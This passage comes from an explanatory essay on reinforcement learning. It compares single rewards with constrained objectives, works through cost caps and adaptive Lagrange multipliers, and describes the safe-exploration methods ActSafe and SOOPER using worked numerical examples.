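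Their evidence from biology is less conclusive. Animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst and pain, and pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait. Part of the human brain may convert different goals into a common currency, but the exchange rate changes with the person's condition, so food is worth more to someone who is hungry. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* concedes that having many drives doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine them into one reward and the state can include the animal's condition, such as how hungry it is. Its objection is instead based on lethal limits. An animal has to keep its temperature within a survivable range, and a large meal doesn't make up for overheating or freezing.

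Under Silver and colleagues' position, an agent with one reward could also develop its own internal goals, as animals did under selection for reproduction. Vamplew and colleagues accept this possibility but think designers can more easily specify several rewards directly. They add that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster when priorities change and can show after an accident which goal it put ahead of another.

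### A cap on expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives danger its own place in the objective. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a reward and a cost, such as 1 for a collision. The agent looks for the policy that achieves

the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,

where d is a cap chosen by the designer.

Such goals can break the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example and as the door also shows. Suppose the agent's risk of falling into a trap must not exceed 10 per cent, and entering the door carries a 20 per cent risk. Entering has an expected return of 16 but exceeds the limit, so the agent prefers the path, which is worth 10. Now suppose a coin toss sends the agent down the path on heads and lets it choose on tails. If it plans to enter on tails, its overall risk is 10 per cent, which is within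 the limit, and its expected return is 13, compared with 10 if it plans to take the path. The agent now prefers to enter on tails, although it rejected the same door before.

A better memory doesn't solve this, because the cap applies to the average over all possible histories, not to any single one. One could conclude that a single reward is inadequate or that the cap is a strange goal. The second conclusion is somewhat persuasive for an agent with one life, because the coin toss doesn't make the door any safer. The cap makes more sense for an operator who has 100 robots and can accept losing ten. The operator should send 50 of them through separate doors at these odds.

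Even so, a cap on risk has an advantage over a penalty when there is an exploration bonus. In the table, entering carries a 30 per cent chance of a trap. One agent loses 80 if it falls into a trap, so entering is worth 14 − 24 = −10 plus the bonus, compared with 10 for the path, and the agent enters whenever the bonus exceeds 20. The other agent can choose at random but must keep its chance of a trap to 10 per cent, so it enters a third of the time, however large the bonus.

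| Bonus for entering | Risk taken with a penalty of 80 | Risk taken with the cap | Penalty that would make the agent indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 13 |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 47 |
| 30 | 30% | 10% | 113 |
| 100 | 30% | 10% | 347 |

Any bonus above 20 outweighs the penalty, but no bonus changes the risk that the capped agent takes. With a small bonus, however, the capped agent takes more risk than the other agent, because the only downside of risk below the cap is the reward it may lose.

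### A penalty that adjusts

The last column of the table shows how penalties and caps are related. For each bonus, some penalty makes the agent indifferent between the door and the path. This is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The agent can find it by raising λ when the expected cost is above the cap and lowering it otherwise:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(expected cost − d))

Here η is the step size. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that when η = 0, λ never changes and the method becomes an ordinary fixed penalty. When η is positive, the weight λ can change over time, but at any given moment the agent is still maximising one sum, the reward minus λ times the cost.

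Suppose there is no bonus, λ starts at 0, η = 100, and a new door with the same odds appears in each round. The agent enters the first door at an expected cost of 0.3, and λ rises to 20. This is above the 13.3 needed to deter the agent, so it takes the path in the second round and λ falls to 10. It then enters again and λ rises to 30. λ then repeats the sequence 30, 20, 10, and the agent enters one door in three, so its average expected cost per round equals the cap.

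Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why the designer can't solve the problem by fixing λ at the correct value, 13.3. At that value, always entering looks as good to the agent as entering a third of the time, although it carries three times the permitted risk. At any other fixed value, the agent either always enters or never does. Szepesvári also shows that if the policy and λ change at different speeds, only the slower one settles. The policy should therefore change more slowly, but almost all the papers that use two speeds make λ the slower one.

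Neural networks make fixed penalties even less reliable. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2. The correct answer is x = π/6. If the weight on sin x is below 1, the penalised problem gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If the weight is above 1, it gives x = 0, where cos x takes its worst possible value. No fixed weight gives π/6, but an adjustable multiplier does, provided a controller damps the multiplier's swings.

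Fixed penalties can also be slow to tune. In a test where a network had to set half its parameters to zero, finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one. Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraints make designers more accountable, because anyone can see when a designer raises a cap, but lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit goals that are open to trade-offs, and that a model can satisfy a constraint in training and break it on new data.

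A multiplier doesn't make learning itself safe. With a bonus of 30 in the door example, λ has to rise above 113, so the agent enters the first six doors in a row. It has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through all six without hitting a trap.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that stays the same over time can't express certain goals, including constrained ones and pure exploration. A count bonus avoids this limit by shrinking as the agent learns, and λ avoids it by rising when the agent takes too much risk. A single reward number can therefore carry both novelty and danger, but the formula that produces it has to change over time.

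### Seeking uncertainty under a safety limit

To be safe while it learns, an agent has to predict harm before acting. A safety critic learns to predict an action's future cost, and the agent takes the action only if the predicted cost is low enough. The critic could be the same network as a fear model, but the agent uses its output to rule out actions instead of subtracting it from the reward. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work with safety critics gave strong results, including on real robots. The paper is more critical of safety filters, which replace unsafe actions just before the agent takes them, because a filter can leave the agent exploring arbitrarily badly.

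ActSafe is optimistic about what the agent can learn and pessimistic about safety. The agent keeps a set of models of its environment that fit the data. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays below the cap even in the worst of these models. Among the accepted policies, it picks the one that leads to the situations where the models' predictions are most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops seeking uncertainty and maximises the task reward.

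These methods use the same uncertainty to attract the agent through the objective and restrain it through the constraint. Suppose σ is the agent's uncertainty about a place, h is the predicted harm of going there, the bonus is 3σ, and the pessimistic harm estimate is h + 2σ. If that estimate is capped at 5, the agent can explore a place with h = 0 when σ is at most 2.5, but a place with h = 4 only when σ is at most 0.5. A single reward equal to the bonus minus the harm estimate would be σ − h, so enough uncertainty would outweigh any predicted harm. Doubling the weight on the harm estimate would make the reward −σ − 2h, and the agent would avoid all uncertainty.

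The capped agent prefers moderate uncertainty without a Wundt curve, and what counts as moderate depends on the predicted harm. A single formula could imitate this with a huge penalty for exceeding 5, but the designer would still have to choose the limit and make the penalty larger than any possible bonus.

As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, ActSafe stays within the cap in every episode and finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly, that the cost function is known, and that the agent starts with at least one safe policy. In two simple control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version without pessimism broke the limits, but ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

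The researchers also tested a practical version that learns from camera images in simulated navigation tasks. It broke the limits far less than its rivals, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. In new tasks with rare rewards, it did much better than an agent that sought only the task reward, and it exceeded the cap once. But all the agents began with 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour did not count against them. This period stands in for supervised practice, according to As and colleagues, who say that a network with random initial weights cannot be safe without some prior knowledge.

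### A safe policy to fall back on

ActSafe's successor, SOOPER, replaces the warm-up with a cautious policy from a simulator or from existing data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the agent explore as long as

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < d.

The estimate is the predicted cost of taking the action under consideration and then following the cautious policy, plus a penalty for uncertainty. If the cap is 10, the cost so far is 4, the predicted cost is 3 and the penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. If the penalty were 4, the total would be 11 and the cautious policy would take over.

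The agent plans inside its learned model of the environment, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. If it would earn at least 8, the handover counts as 8, so the agent looks for safe routes that are worth more. This penalises a handover less than a final reward of 0 would. It also turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, because the cap determines when an episode ends. That is a point in favour of using one number, although the agent still needs a separate cost estimate to know when to hand over.

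Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER pursues the task and explores at the same time. Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER respects the cap throughout learning with high probability, and that its average regret per episode approaches zero. In five simulated tasks where the physics differed from the physics used to train the cautious policy, it never exceeded the cap and earned at least as much reward as any rival that also stayed within it. They then trained it on a real, small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it finished with about twice the reward of the cautious policy without exceeding the cap.

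### What a cap requires

These methods work only if someone first defines danger. As and colleagues assume a known cost function, and SOOPER's practical version can learn costs only from examples that carry a cost signal. If nobody assigns a cost to spilling acid, a cap on collisions won't prevent a spill. A cap also doesn't solve the problem of expressing "always be able to return" in an unknown environment, because the cost is attached to states and actions, just like a reward.

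The designer must also choose the period the cap covers. If the cap allows a 10 per cent chance of harm per episode, an agent that uses all of it has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten episodes without harm. Meeting a cap exactly can require random choices, as at the door. Szepesvári notes that it is hard to persuade people to accept these in many applications because they raise questions of accountability and explainability. But if we allow only deterministic policies, even checking whether any of them meets the limits can be computationally intractable.

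A cap that is too strict stops learning altogether. In the idealised version of ActSafe, a new policy counts as safe if

worst plausible cost of a known safe policy + difference between the two policies ≤ d,

where the difference is measured in possible extra cost. If the cap is 10 and the known policy's worst plausible cost is 6, the agent can try policies that differ from it by up to 4. Once more data lower the worst plausible cost to 3, it can try policies that differ by up to 7. But if the cap is 0, the permitted difference is also 0, and the agent can never try anything that might have a different cost.

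The untried door has the same effect under a looser cap. If walking the safe path reveals nothing about the door, the worst plausible chance of a trap stays at 100 per cent, and a 10 per cent cap keeps the agent from ever choosing to enter outright. SOOPER's cautious policy doesn't help if it has never used the door either. Wendl and colleagues also rely on resets between episodes, and they list learning without resets as an open problem.
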